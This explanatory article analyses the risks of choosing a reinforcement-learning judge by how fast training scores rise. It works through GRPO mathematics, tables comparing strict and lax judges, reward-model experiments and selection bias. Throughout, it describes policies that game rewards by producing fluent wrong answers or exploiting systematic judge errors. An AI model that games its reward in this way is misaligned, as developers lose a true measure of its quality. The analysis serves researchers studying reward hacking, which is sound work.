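# Risks of choosing the reward signal according to how fast training improves

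## What it means to choose a reward signal by training speed

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers to a set of prompts, a scoring mechanism rates them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. The scores are the reward signal. Developers can often choose among several sources for the scores, and one way to choose is to train briefly with each source and keep the one under which the model improves fastest. How safe this is depends on what counts as improvement.

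### Policy, judge and gold reward

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because for each prompt it defines a probability distribution over possible answers. The judge is whatever produces the training score. In mathematics, the judge can be a program that compares the final answer with an answer key, and in programming, a set of tests that the code has to pass. For open-ended questions, the judge is usually another language model. It may be a reward model, which developers train on comparisons between answers to score quality, or a general-purpose model prompted to give a verdict.

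Many judges of open-ended work apply a rubric, a list of written criteria with weights. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to compute the reward. A language model marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. If the weights add up to 10, an answer that meets only the criteria with weights 5 and 3 earns 0.8.

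The gold reward is the answer quality developers actually want, and the judge's score is a proxy for it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this relation. Training maximizes the expected proxy reward over the policy's answers, in the hope that the expected gold reward, which nobody can observe directly, rises with it. The two rewards can differ for mundane reasons. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives the example of a program that compares strings and so may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. It also cites language-model judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon. For experiments, researchers need a stand-in for the gold reward. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three leading models from different developers and kept the panel's verdicts out of training.

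Reward hacking is raising the proxy reward in ways that do not raise the gold reward, though *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses "hack" for any single wrong answer that the judge accepts. Under either definition, the model need not intend to cheat. Repeated reward is enough, as *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies hack them in large-scale training. It did use them for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage.

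### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Much of the evidence on judges comes from one training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). A training method needs a baseline, some idea of what score to expect on a prompt, in order to tell whether an answer did well. The older method PPO trains a second large network to supply that baseline. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average score. Each answer then receives an advantage:

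A = (score of the answer − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. A cap limits how far one update can move the policy, and a penalty discourages large departures from a reference model. DeepSeek-R1's training used groups of 16 answers per question.

If a pass/fail judge accepts two answers in a group of eight, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected answer about −0.58. An accepted answer gets the same +1.73 even if it is wrong, because correctness affects the advantage only through the judge's verdict. As Gupta and Joshi note, GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the judge accepts, including false positives.

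The formula also makes every advantage zero when all eight answers get the same score, so the policy learns nothing from that prompt. *RePO* (2025) attributes such ties mainly to tasks that are too easy or too hard, and to policies whose answers have become too alike.

### A team with four judges

Suppose a team wants to train a model to answer medical questions and has four candidate judges: a large language model with a detailed rubric, a small, cheap model with the same rubric, a reward model from a public leaderboard, and a program that looks for key terms from a reference answer. The team can afford only one long training run, so it first does four short trial runs that differ only in the judge. After a hundred steps, it picks the judge whose scores climbed fastest for the long run.

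The selection rule is the procedure that decides which judge supplies the reward next. The team's rule sounds sensible, and leniency is not one of its stated criteria.

### Four quantities that "fastest" can refer to

The most obvious measure of training speed is the rise in the judge's own score. Every training run logs this score, so comparing runs requires no extra measurement. But two judges may use different scales, so a rise of 0.2 under one may reflect less improvement than a rise of 0.1 under the other.

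Training speed can also mean how fast the training loss falls, where the loss is the number the optimizer tries to minimize. This measure suits methods that learn from pairs of answers, one of which the judge preferred, because the loss falls as the policy gives the preferred answer more probability relative to the other. *LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that picks reward models this way. Under GRPO the loss is less informative, because the advantages within each group add up to zero however the judge scores the answers.

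A team can also try to forecast speed before any training by using reward variance, which measures how widely a judge's scores spread over the current policy's answers to one prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly drawn answers, so a judge that gives every answer 0.7 has a variance of zero. To estimate it, the team only needs to sample some answers and score them. Razin and colleagues found that initial reward variance closely tracked the early rise in the training score.

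Finally, "fastest" can mean the fastest rise in an independent measure, such as accuracy on labeled questions kept out of training, physicians' ratings, or the verdicts of a judge not used in the reward.

The team could calculate the judge's score, the training loss and the reward variance without finding out whether a single answer was right, because all three depend on the judge's own verdicts. When the judge accepts a wrong answer, its score goes up, the loss treats the answer as preferred, and the gap between that answer and the rejected ones adds to the variance as if it were useful separation. Gandhudi (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, makes the general point that a rising reward and a hack look the same when nobody has measured the judge's distance from the true objective. Only an independent measure, which can go down while the judge's score goes up, can reveal the judge's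 errors.

Which reward looks best can depend on which measure of performance is used. *SeekJudge* (2026) trained models to operate computer programs under several rewards. The rule-based reward produced the highest success rate on the training tasks, where the same rules were also used to measure success. On test tasks, the policies trained with the SeekJudge reward did better by 3.3 percentage points, about 2.9 times the standard error.

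However, a measure of the results may be only partly independent of the reward signal. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did almost exactly what the team in the example does, but with a better measure. They trained the same model with the same GRPO settings under each of five judges, then compared the resulting policies by the rubric scores that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave them. The untrained model scored 0.232. The best judge, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, raised the score to 0.643. The same kind of classifier on an 8-billion-parameter model reached only 0.506, although it had been slightly more accurate on a fixed set of answers. But GPT-4o had also labeled the data used to train the classifiers, so a policy that picked up GPT-4o's quirks would have scored well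 too. In a blind comparison, members of the research team preferred the winning policy's answers to the untrained model's in 72 of 100 cases. They didn't compare it with the policies trained under the other judges, so the result is stronger evidence that the training worked than that the winning judge was the best choice.

### Who or what makes the choice

In the example, a person chooses between runs. Each run starts from the same model, there are few choices, and the person can read some answers before deciding. Xie and colleagues worked in this setting.

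In other cases, an algorithm switches between reward models within a run. LASeR selects one reward model for each batch of prompts, trains on that batch, and uses the resulting loss to inform later selections. Every reward model used in the run changes the same policy, so the candidates are no longer compared from the same starting point. The algorithm also makes these choices too often for anyone to inspect each one.

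A system can also rewrite its judge or rubric as it learns. The candidates can't all be tested in advance, because new ones appear in response to the policy's latest answers. *DeepSeekMath* describes an early, related method in which the reward model was periodically retrained on fresh answers from the policy, mixed with 10% of older data, because an old reward model may not be able to supervise a policy that has changed. This method did not select for speed. A system adds a selection rule to the same loop if it keeps a revision because scores rise faster or because the revised rubric separates the current answers more strongly.

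### Why developers look at speed

The most obvious reason to choose a reward signal by training speed is cost. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every sampled answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) estimated that scoring a set of medical tasks cost $133.20 per thousand with the reference judge Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with the small open model Gemma 4 26B. At those prices, scoring 96,000 answers would cost roughly $12,800 with Opus and $43 with Gemma. Plesner and colleagues found the reference judges too expensive to use in training. Trial runs also cost money, and a rule that picks a signal after a hundred steps saves most of the price of four full runs.

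A second reason to change judges when the training curve is flat is that the judge may be giving nearly the same score to everything the policy currently produces. Such a judge can be accurate and still useless for training. Xie and colleagues suggest this may explain their result, because the larger classifiers gave more answers scores near the limit of the scale, which left GRPO little variation to learn from.

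No one reliably knows in advance which judge will be best for training, either. Plesner and colleagues screened 52 models as judges, kept 12 for further testing, and found that agreement with their reference judges did not consistently identify the best one for training. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the references more closely than Grok 4.20 did, yet the policy trained with GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.37, while the one trained with Grok 4.20 scored 0.46. Agreement did help to identify very weak judges. If testing judges on fixed answers cannot show which is best, it is reasonable to try the candidates in training, and the remaining question is what to measure during the trial.

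### Lax judges and noisy judges

A lax judge accepts many answers that the gold reward would reject. Its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts, measures how lax it is. Some publications instead report wrongful acceptances as a share of all verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues do so in their comparison of candidate judges, where one model's figure is 37.1% on medical criteria. Its false-positive rate as defined here must be higher, because only some of the criteria it marked were unmet.

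Judges for the same task can have very different error rates. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on a set of mathematics problems in which a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of the right ones. A language model accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones.

A noisy judge errs at random, regardless of what the answer contains. If it accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, a right answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.2. The gap is 0.6, down from 1 with a perfect judge, but right answers still earn more, and over many samples the errors tend to cancel. Gupta and Joshi give the general rule that the gap equals one minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate (the share of right answers that the judge rejects), and that the policy learns in the right direction as long as the gap is positive.

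Lax judges are a concern when their errors are systematic. Such judges accept wrong answers that share some feature, such as a confident opening or a familiar keyword, and a policy can learn to produce that feature. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports arithmetic experiments in which moderate random noise mostly delayed learning, while systematic false positives left some policies stuck at a lower level of performance and made others collapse. The false-positive rate alone does not distinguish these cases, because random and systematic errors can produce the same rate.

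### When speed favors the lax judge

Suppose that of every hundred answers from the team's starting model, 20 are correct, 30 are wrong but fluent and full of medical terms, and 50 are plainly poor. A careful judge accepts only the 20 correct answers. A lax judge also accepts the 30 fluent wrong ones, for a total of 50, so its false-positive rate is 30 out of 80, or 37.5%. If a hundred steps of training turn poor answers into fluent ones more easily than into correct ones, scores rise faster under the lax judge, and the team keeps that judge. But if nearly all the answers had been fluent from the start, the lax judge would have accepted almost all of them before training, its scores would have stayed flat, and the team would have discarded it by the same rule.

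Real runs resemble both cases. Mahmoud and colleagues trained on medical questions with a weak judge and examined the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit. The share of these that their whole panel rejected grew from 39% to 65% over the run, so hacking contributed to the rise in reward. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found a different pattern in small models that learned to program against incomplete tests. The tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points with no measured gain on held-out tasks, but the wrong programs passed at a steady rate from the first steps. Comparing final scores would therefore have counted that inflation in the tests' favor, while comparing increases in score would largely have excluded it. The question is which policies, judges, trial lengths and measures of speed lead a selection rule to favor the lax judge when nobody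 intended it to.

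## Why the fastest judge need not be the most accurate

A judge's scores can rise quickly while the answers improve slowly. A short calculation gives each rate for an idealized policy in which the probability of each answer grows or shrinks in proportion to the answer's advantage, which is its score minus the policy's current average score.

### Two rates from one update

Take a single prompt. Let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives answer y, r(y) the judge's score for that answer, and g(y) its gold reward. Write r̄ and ḡ for the averages of r and g over the policy's answers. The idealized policy follows this rule:

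rate of change of π(y) = π(y) × (r(y) − r̄)

The average score r̄ is the sum of π(y) × r(y) over all answers, so it changes at a rate equal to the sum of r(y) × π(y) × (r(y) − r̄). Because the deviations from r̄ average to zero, replacing the first r(y) with r(y) − r̄ leaves the sum unchanged. The result is the average squared deviation, which is the reward variance:

rate of change of r̄ = Var(r)

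The same steps for the gold reward give a covariance:

rate of change of ḡ = Cov(r, g)

The covariance is the average of (r(y) − r̄) × (g(y) − ḡ). It is large when the answers the judge scores above average are also better than average, and negative when they are worse. A rule that picks the judge whose score rises fastest maximizes the variance, which does not include the gold reward.

Both results come from evolutionary biology, with answers in place of genotypes and scores in place of fitness. *The Price equation program* (2018) gives the general form, in which selection changes a trait's average by the trait's covariance with fitness. When the trait is fitness itself, this covariance is the variance of fitness, and the result is Fisher's fundamental theorem. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) rederives the theorem for its own setting.

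The covariance has three factors:

Cov(r, g) = correlation of r and g × standard deviation of r × standard deviation of g

The standard deviation of g depends only on the policy and the gold reward, so it is the same for every candidate judge. A judge can therefore speed up training either by agreeing closely with the gold reward or by spreading its scores widely. Spread contributes to true progress here, which is one reason not to dismiss speed as a criterion.

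### What the calculation assumes

*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) derives the idealized rule for policies trained by natural gradient, a method that measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that ordinary gradient ascent gives a similar but not identical rule. The natural gradient requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every model parameter, as Razin and colleagues point out, so developers of language models use ordinary gradients.

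*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) derives the corresponding equations for GRPO. Plain GRPO in effect weights each answer by its probability twice, so the probabilities of common answers change faster than under the idealized rule, and those of rare answers change more slowly. Penalizing each step for moving away from the current policy restores the idealized rule. GRPO's cap on the size of an update has no first-order effect when the steps are small. Sampling a finite group of answers adds random fluctuations, which shrink with the square root of the group size.

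The calculation also assumes that the judge is fixed and gives a given answer the same score every time. The two rates hold only for the current policy, because the variance and covariance change as the policy changes.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets this as an adaptive step size, with larger steps where the scores are close together. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) finds that with pass/fail rewards, GRPO still maximizes the chance of a correct answer, but on a stretched scale. If the judge makes mistakes, GRPO instead maximizes the chance that the judge accepts the answer.

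In the idealized calculation, the division changes the two rates to:

rate of change of r̄ = standard deviation of r

rate of change of ḡ = correlation of r and g × standard deviation of g

At the start of a trial under GRPO, all the candidate judges face the same policy, and the rate at which the score climbs depends only on how widely a judge spreads its scores. That spread has no effect on true progress, which depends only on how well the scores correlate with the gold reward. A team that picks the judge with the steepest curve is therefore picking the one with the widest spread.

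A proxy's correlation with the true reward may not last. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves a lower bound on improvement in the true reward for proxies that correlate with it under the starting policy, and explains why the correlation can break down as training moves away from that policy. In its traffic simulation, the policy that hacked the reward made cars stop indefinitely on on-ramps. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the correlation measured on ordinary driving held little information about it.

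### A strict judge and a lax judge

Pass/fail judges make the two rates easy to compute. Let p be the share of the policy's answers that are right, a the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and f its false-positive rate. The judge's overall acceptance rate is q = p × a + (1 − p) × f, and

Var(r) = q × (1 − q)

Cov(r, g) = p × (1 − p) × (a − f)

In an example with invented numbers, a strict judge accepts 90% of right answers and no wrong ones, while a lax judge accepts every right answer and 40% of wrong ones.

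| Share of answers right | Judge | Acceptance rate | Variance (rise in score) | Covariance (rise in accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Strict | 9% | 0.082 | 0.081 |
| 10% | Lax | 46% | 0.248 | 0.054 |
| 80% | Strict | 72% | 0.202 | 0.144 |
| 80% | Lax | 88% | 0.106 | 0.096 |

When 10% of the answers are right, the score rises three times as fast under the lax judge as under the strict one, but accuracy rises only two-thirds as fast, so a team that chooses the judge by how fast the score rises picks the lax one.

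With GRPO's division, the score rises 1.7 times as fast under the lax judge as under the strict one, a smaller gap than without the division, but accuracy rises 38% as fast, a larger gap. The accuracy gap is a little smaller when groups are small. In a group of eight, the strict judge gives every answer the same verdict 47% of the time, which leaves nothing to learn from, while the lax judge does so about 1% of the time. Counting those ties, accuracy rises about 53% as fast under the lax judge as under the strict one. The lax judge's mixed verdicts therefore help training, but too little to make up for its errors.

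### Speed favors an acceptance rate near one half

The variance q × (1 − q) depends only on the fraction q of answers the judge accepts, not on which ones, and it peaks when the judge accepts half of them.

For a judge that accepts every right answer, the acceptance rate reaches one half at a false-positive rate of

f = (0.5 − p) / (1 − p)

When 10% of answers are right, the formula gives 0.4 / 0.9, or about 44%. So among all judges that accept every right answer, the one that looks fastest also accepts about 44% of the wrong answers. This share rises as the task gets harder, from 29% when 30% of answers are right to 49% when 1% are right. When at least 50% are right, the judge of this kind that looks fastest accepts no wrong answers.

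This is why the preference reverses in the lower half of the table. When 80% of answers are right, the lax judge accepts nearly every answer, so its scores hardly vary. Training then improves faster with the strict judge, which is also the better teacher. For these two judges, the switch happens when 40% of answers are right.

On easy tasks, though, choosing a judge by training speed can favor one that is too strict. Suppose 80% of the answers are right and a judge rejects all the wrong answers along with 37.5% of the right ones. It accepts exactly half of the answers, so its variance is 0.25, compared with 0.16 for a judge that makes no mistakes. The team would therefore pick the stricter judge, even though its covariance with correctness is only 0.10, compared with 0.16 for the perfect judge.

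Other research uses the same mathematics to find the most informative examples for a given reward. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that, under GRPO with pass/fail rewards, the upper bound on the gradient's size grows with the standard deviation of the rewards and is highest when passes and fails are evenly split. *MMR1* (2025) gives a lower bound on expected improvement that grows with the reward variance. When the reward is fixed, an even split points to tasks of medium difficulty, but when the judge can vary too, it may mean only that the judge accepts enough wrong answers to balance passes and fails. The same ambiguity affects systems that keep the rubric criteria on which answers differ most.

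### The length of the trial

In the example with 10% of answers right, how much more the score rises under the lax judge than under the strict one depends on when the team compares them. The figures here use the rule without GRPO's division, and one unit of time is the time in which the odds of an accepted answer against a rejected one grow by a factor of about 2.7. After one unit, the lax judge's score has risen by 0.24 and the strict judge's by 0.12, but accuracy is 15% under the lax judge and 22% under the strict one. After about two and a half units, both scores have risen by 0.45, and accuracy is 20% under the lax judge and 55% under the strict one.

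From then on, the strict judge's score has risen more than the lax judge's, because it started at 0.09 and has more room to grow. A longer trial would therefore have led the team to the better judge, but only if the team compared increases, since the lax judge's score would still be higher, at 0.91 to 0.54.

Under the lax judge, accuracy never exceeds 22%. Right answers and accepted wrong answers earn the same score, so they become more common at the same rate, and their ratio stays at its initial 10 to 36. This resembles the plateaus that Egashira and colleagues saw with systematic false positives.

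### When the errors are random

The lax judge's score rises faster only because its errors are systematic. If it always accepts the same 40% of wrong answers, the policy can raise its score by giving those answers more often. If it instead accepts any wrong answer with a 40% chance, all wrong answers have the same expected score, and the policy can raise its score only by becoming more accurate. The speed then depends on the variance of expected score across answers, which is p × (1 − p) × (a − f)², where p is the share of answers that are correct, and a and f are the rates at which the judge accepts correct and wrong answers. With random errors at the same rates, this variance is 0.032 for the lax judge and 0.073 for the strict one, so the strict judge's score rises faster.

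In this case, a team's choice of judge depends on how it measures speed. It picks the strict judge if it watches the score climb, but the lax one if it forecasts speed from the variance of single verdicts. Random verdicts also spread the scores, so that variance is still 0.248 for the lax judge and 0.082 for the strict one.

Rad and colleagues analyzed GRPO under random errors. They found that if the difference a − f is positive, which is Gupta and Joshi's condition for learning in the right direction, accuracy eventually approaches 100%, and noise affects only how long that takes. At a difference of 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect judge. If the difference is negative, accuracy falls toward zero. In experiments with artificial noise, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on Python programming tasks switched from learning to unlearning when the difference crossed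 zero, as predicted.

The theory even contains an argument for lenient judges late in training. The remaining error eventually falls as the inverse square of training time if the judge never rejects a right answer, but only as the inverse of training time if it sometimes does. The decline is slower in the second case because false rejections keep the spread of rewards, which GRPO divides by, above zero.

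These results do not apply to the lax judge with systematic errors, whose accuracy stops at 22% even though a − f is 0.6. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that theories of noisy judges, including this one, treat errors as independent.

Random false acceptances can also do more harm than random false rejections. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports GRPO runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with artificial errors of each kind. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 48.4% with clean verdicts, 47.8% when the judge falsely rejected 10% of right answers, and 46.8% when it falsely accepted 10% of wrong ones. The difference a − f is 0.9 in both noisy runs, so it cannot explain the gap between them. GRPO's division by the spread of rewards can explain it, at least on hard prompts. When 10% of answers are right, false acceptances push the acceptance rate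 toward one half, which widens the spread, and the formula predicts 27% slower true progress than with false rejections. On easy prompts, it predicts the reverse.

### Low variance means slow learning

Researchers had evidence that a reward model's accuracy was a poor guide to how well it would train a language model before they had a theory to explain this. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small T5 language models to write long answers to factual questions, using reward models of varying accuracy for relevance, factuality and completeness. The best language models came from reward models of moderate accuracy. Compared with the most accurate reward models, the most successful ones gave more variable scores for relevance and completeness, but less variable scores for factuality. The evidence is weakened by the use of three other reward models to evaluate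 the results, because these were only 70% to 78% accurate, about the same as the most accurate reward models used in training.

Razin and colleagues then gave an explanation based on optimization. They define accuracy as the share of pairs of answers that a reward model ranks correctly. Accuracy doesn't depend on how far apart the two scores are, but variance does.

The first theorem of Razin and colleagues covers any policy that writes text one token at a time by the standard method. To raise the expected reward on a prompt by a given amount, training needs at least a constant divided by the cube root of the average starting reward variance across the training prompts. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to increases in the gold reward as well as the proxy. The proof builds on the earlier result that the gradient vanishes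 when the variance is low. Because a gradient that starts small could still grow quickly, they also show that the higher derivatives vanish, which prevents this.

The theorem works in one direction only. Low variance guarantees slow learning, but high variance guarantees nothing about the gold reward.

The second theorem compares two reward models under a simplified policy that has a separate adjustable parameter for each answer. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which the gold reward takes arbitrarily long to rise, and an almost completely inaccurate one under which it rises fast. The accurate model ranks all answers correctly but gives them nearly equal scores. The inaccurate one gives a single good answer the top score and may rank the rest backward. A more general version of the theorem gives such pairs for almost any two levels of accuracy. The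 theorem therefore does not imply that accurate reward models are worse for training, since at nearly every level of accuracy some reward models raise the gold reward quickly and others slowly.

GRPO's division weakens this construction because it stretches squeezed scores back out. In practice the correction is imperfect because, with a finite sample, the small differences may be mostly noise, which the division also amplifies. Razin and colleagues raise this concern about multiplying rewards by a constant, and in their preliminary experiments such rescaling did not change the results.

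A third theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the starting policy. The same reward model can give clearly different scores to one policy's likely answers and nearly equal scores to another's. In the pass/fail example, too, the judge that was faster when the policy got 10% of answers right was slower when it got 80% right.

How much accuracy matters also depends on the method. In best-of-N sampling, a system draws several answers and returns the one with the highest score, without training the policy. Only the order of the scores affects which answer it returns, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method.

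### Variance and progress in experiments

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used a public reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on its preferences, varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy's own answers. They made a sixth, which was perfectly accurate but had low variance, by shrinking the gold scores a thousandfold on half of the prompts. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with each of the six and with the gold reward itself. The training method, RLOO, compares answers to the same prompt, as GRPO does, but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. All the reward models were on a common scale.

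After one epoch, which in these experiments covered half of the training prompts, a reward model's initial variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the rise in its own score and 0.83 with the rise in the gold reward. Accuracy measured on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28 with the rise in the gold reward, while a simple average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. The perfectly accurate reward model with low variance led to much slower progress than the less accurate ones.

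These figures come from about half a dozen reward models, one of them built to illustrate the point. The correlation between variance and gold gain, 0.83 here, was only 0.26 to 0.41 in four further setups with a smaller policy and changes to its earlier training, the gold reward or the scaling. The correlation between variance and the rise in the proxy score stayed higher, at 0.66 to 0.94. Variance therefore predicted how fast the training score would rise much more reliably than how fast the answers would improve, as expected from the two formulas.

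In a second set of experiments, closer to the choice a development team would face, Razin and colleagues trained six policies with each of four public reward models. For every policy, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance and produced the largest rise in its own score. It was also the least accurate on the policies' own answers, ordering 64% to 68% of pairs correctly, compared with 70% to 76% for the others.

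| Policy | Proxy gain with RM-Gemma-2B | Gold gain with RM-Gemma-2B | Largest gold gain, and the reward model behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.474 | 0.108 | 0.176 (GRM-Gemma-2-2B) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.583 | 0.094 | 0.167 (GRM-Llama-3.2-3B) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 0.898 | 0.274 | 0.320 (RM-Tulu-V2-8B) |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 0.870 | 0.243 | 0.272 (GRM-Llama-3.2-3B) |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.339 | 0.101 | 0.124 (GRM-Llama-3.2-3B) |
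| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.255 | 0.094 | 0.099 (GRM-Llama-3.2-3B) |

A team that chose by proxy gain would have picked RM-Gemma-2B for all six policies and never gotten the best result. It would have lost from 44% of the available gold gain for Pythia-2.8B down to 5% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, though the 5% is within the variation between runs. Choosing by accuracy on the policy's own answers would have worked better here. It finds the best reward model for three policies, and for a fourth it leaves a tie that includes the best one.

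Still, every one of these runs raised the gold reward, including those that used RM-Gemma-2B, which was a worse training signal than the alternatives. The experiments went through the training prompts only once, and they measure ordinary inaccuracy more than the deliberate-looking exploits that appear in longer runs with weak judges.

### When a faster proxy beats the gold reward

Training speed also indicates something about how well a reward model teaches. In the Pythia-2.8B experiments, training on some of the learned reward models raised the gold reward faster during the first couple of epochs than training on the gold reward itself. The lead was larger in one other setup. With long enough training, however, the gold reward leveled off sooner under the learned reward models and sometimes fell. Accurate reward models also reached a given gold reward with less change to the policy.

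According to the covariance formula, training on a proxy can improve the policy faster early on than training on the gold reward itself. On the common scale, the gold reward had a variance of 0.256, and the reward model trained entirely on the policy's own answers had a variance of 0.630. Its standard deviation was about 1.6 times as large, so training on it is faster as long as its correlation with the gold reward is above roughly 0.64. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes this advantage in the idealized calculation because only the correlation then matters, and no proxy can correlate better with the gold reward than the gold reward does with itself.

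*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, gives another explanation that does not depend on variance alone. It sorts a judge's errors by their effect on training. A wrong score usually does little harm if it is below the policy's current average or belongs to an answer the policy almost never gives. A high score for a bad answer can lead to reward hacking. An undeserved middling score can also do harm, because the policy may settle on a common bad answer that scores fairly well and take a long time to move away from it.

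Some of a judge's errors speed up training for the same reason. Suppose a mediocre answer is much more common than the best one. Under an accurate reward, ordinary gradient training first moves toward the mediocre answer, and the gradient nearly vanishes once the policy gives that answer almost every time. If the judge wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low score, training skips this stage. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

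A judge that scores mediocre answers as low as bad ones would do badly in a short trial, even if the team measured the gold reward. Suppose a policy gives the best answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 20% of the time and bad ones otherwise, with gold rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. Under the idealized rule without division, the gold reward at first rises about 17 times as fast with a judge that scores everything accurately as with one that gives the mediocre answer −1. But after four units of time, the average gold reward is 0.82 with the accurate judge and 0.95 with the stricter one. An independent measure keeps the team from rewarding false acceptances, but a fast early rise in that measure doesn't guarantee a good final result.

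Shang and colleagues found a practical example of this in tasks where an answer had to satisfy two constraints. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, giving either half credit for each constraint or credit only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, half credit could lead the policy to learn only that one, while all-or-nothing credit could lead it to learn both. But when the two constraints were about equally easy, both schemes tended to work, and in some unequal cases half credit succeeded where all-or-nothing credit failed. If a policy almost never produces a fully correct answer, all-or-nothing credit gives it almost nothing to learn from.

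Accuracy is not a dependable replacement for speed either. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and compared the reward models' accuracy with the resulting gold gains. They then adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore errors likely to be harmless. The adjustment usually helped, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Accuracy on a public benchmark was a much worse guide than accuracy on examples from the training prompts.

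## What goes wrong when the best-looking of several judges is picked

The examples of strict and lax judges used exact acceptance rates. A team that runs short trials sees only one noisy measurement per judge, the rise in score, and picks the judge with the largest rise. That rise tends to overstate what training with the chosen judge will achieve, even if the team makes such a choice only once.

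### Three parts of a measured gain

The rise in score under each judge has three parts:

measured progress = true gain + inflation + noise

The true gain is the rise in the gold reward. Inflation is the extra rise that comes from the judge's errors. Noise comes from chance differences between trials, such as the random seed and the sample of prompts. Rerunning the trial with the same judge would change the noise but not the inflation.

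Suppose a team tries ten judges, and the progress measured with each is the sum of true gain, inflation and noise. These three parts vary independently from judge to judge and follow normal distributions, with invented standard deviations of 1 point for true gain, 2 for inflation and 2 for noise. Variances add, so measured progress has a variance of 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 and a standard deviation of 3. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring judge looks about 4.6 points better than the average judge.

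Each part contributes to that lead in proportion to its variance. True gain therefore accounts for one ninth of the lead, about 0.5 points, and inflation and noise account for about 2.05 points each. The team has still done better than it would have by picking a judge at random, but only by about 0.5 points.

### More trial runs remove only the noise

The team could run each judge several times and average the results. It could also replace the judge's own score with an unbiased measure of the gold reward, which removes the inflation. The table gives the winner's average lead, in points, over the average judge in each case.

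| Trials per judge | Measure | Apparent lead | True gain | Inflation | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Judge's score | 4.62 | 0.51 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| 4 | Judge's score | 3.77 | 0.63 | 2.51 | 0.63 |
| Unlimited | Judge's score | 3.44 | 0.69 | 2.75 | 0 |
| 1 | Unbiased measure | 3.44 | 0.69 | 0 | 2.75 |
| 4 | Unbiased measure | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0 | 1.09 |
| Unlimited | Unbiased measure | 1.54 | 1.54 | 0 | 0 |

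When judges are compared by their own scores, the winner looks about 3.4 points better than average even with unlimited trials. About 0.7 of that is real and 2.8 is inflation, because more trials remove noise but not bias. With an unbiased measure, four trials per judge are enough to pick a better judge than any number of trials with the judges' own scores.

Adding candidate judges widens the gap between how good the winner looks and how good it is. With 100 judges and one trial each, the winner looks 7.5 points better than average but is actually 0.8 points better.

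The example assumes that true gain and inflation are independent, which is optimistic. In the earlier example with 10% of answers right, the lax judge had more inflation than the strict one and less true gain. If the correlation between true gain and inflation across the ten judges is −0.5, the winner's true gain is on average no better than that of a judge picked at random. At −0.8, it is 0.4 points worse than average after one trial per judge and 0.7 points worse after unlimited trials. More trials make the result worse because the extra data helps the team find the most inflated judge.

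### One analysis can still involve a choice

A team that tried only one judge may still get a misleadingly good result if different data would have led it to try a different judge. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) makes the same point about psychologists who run only one analysis. Psychologists typically call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. That calculation assumes that they would have run the same analysis on any data. If different data would have led to a different analysis, the chance of finding something significant is higher than 5%.

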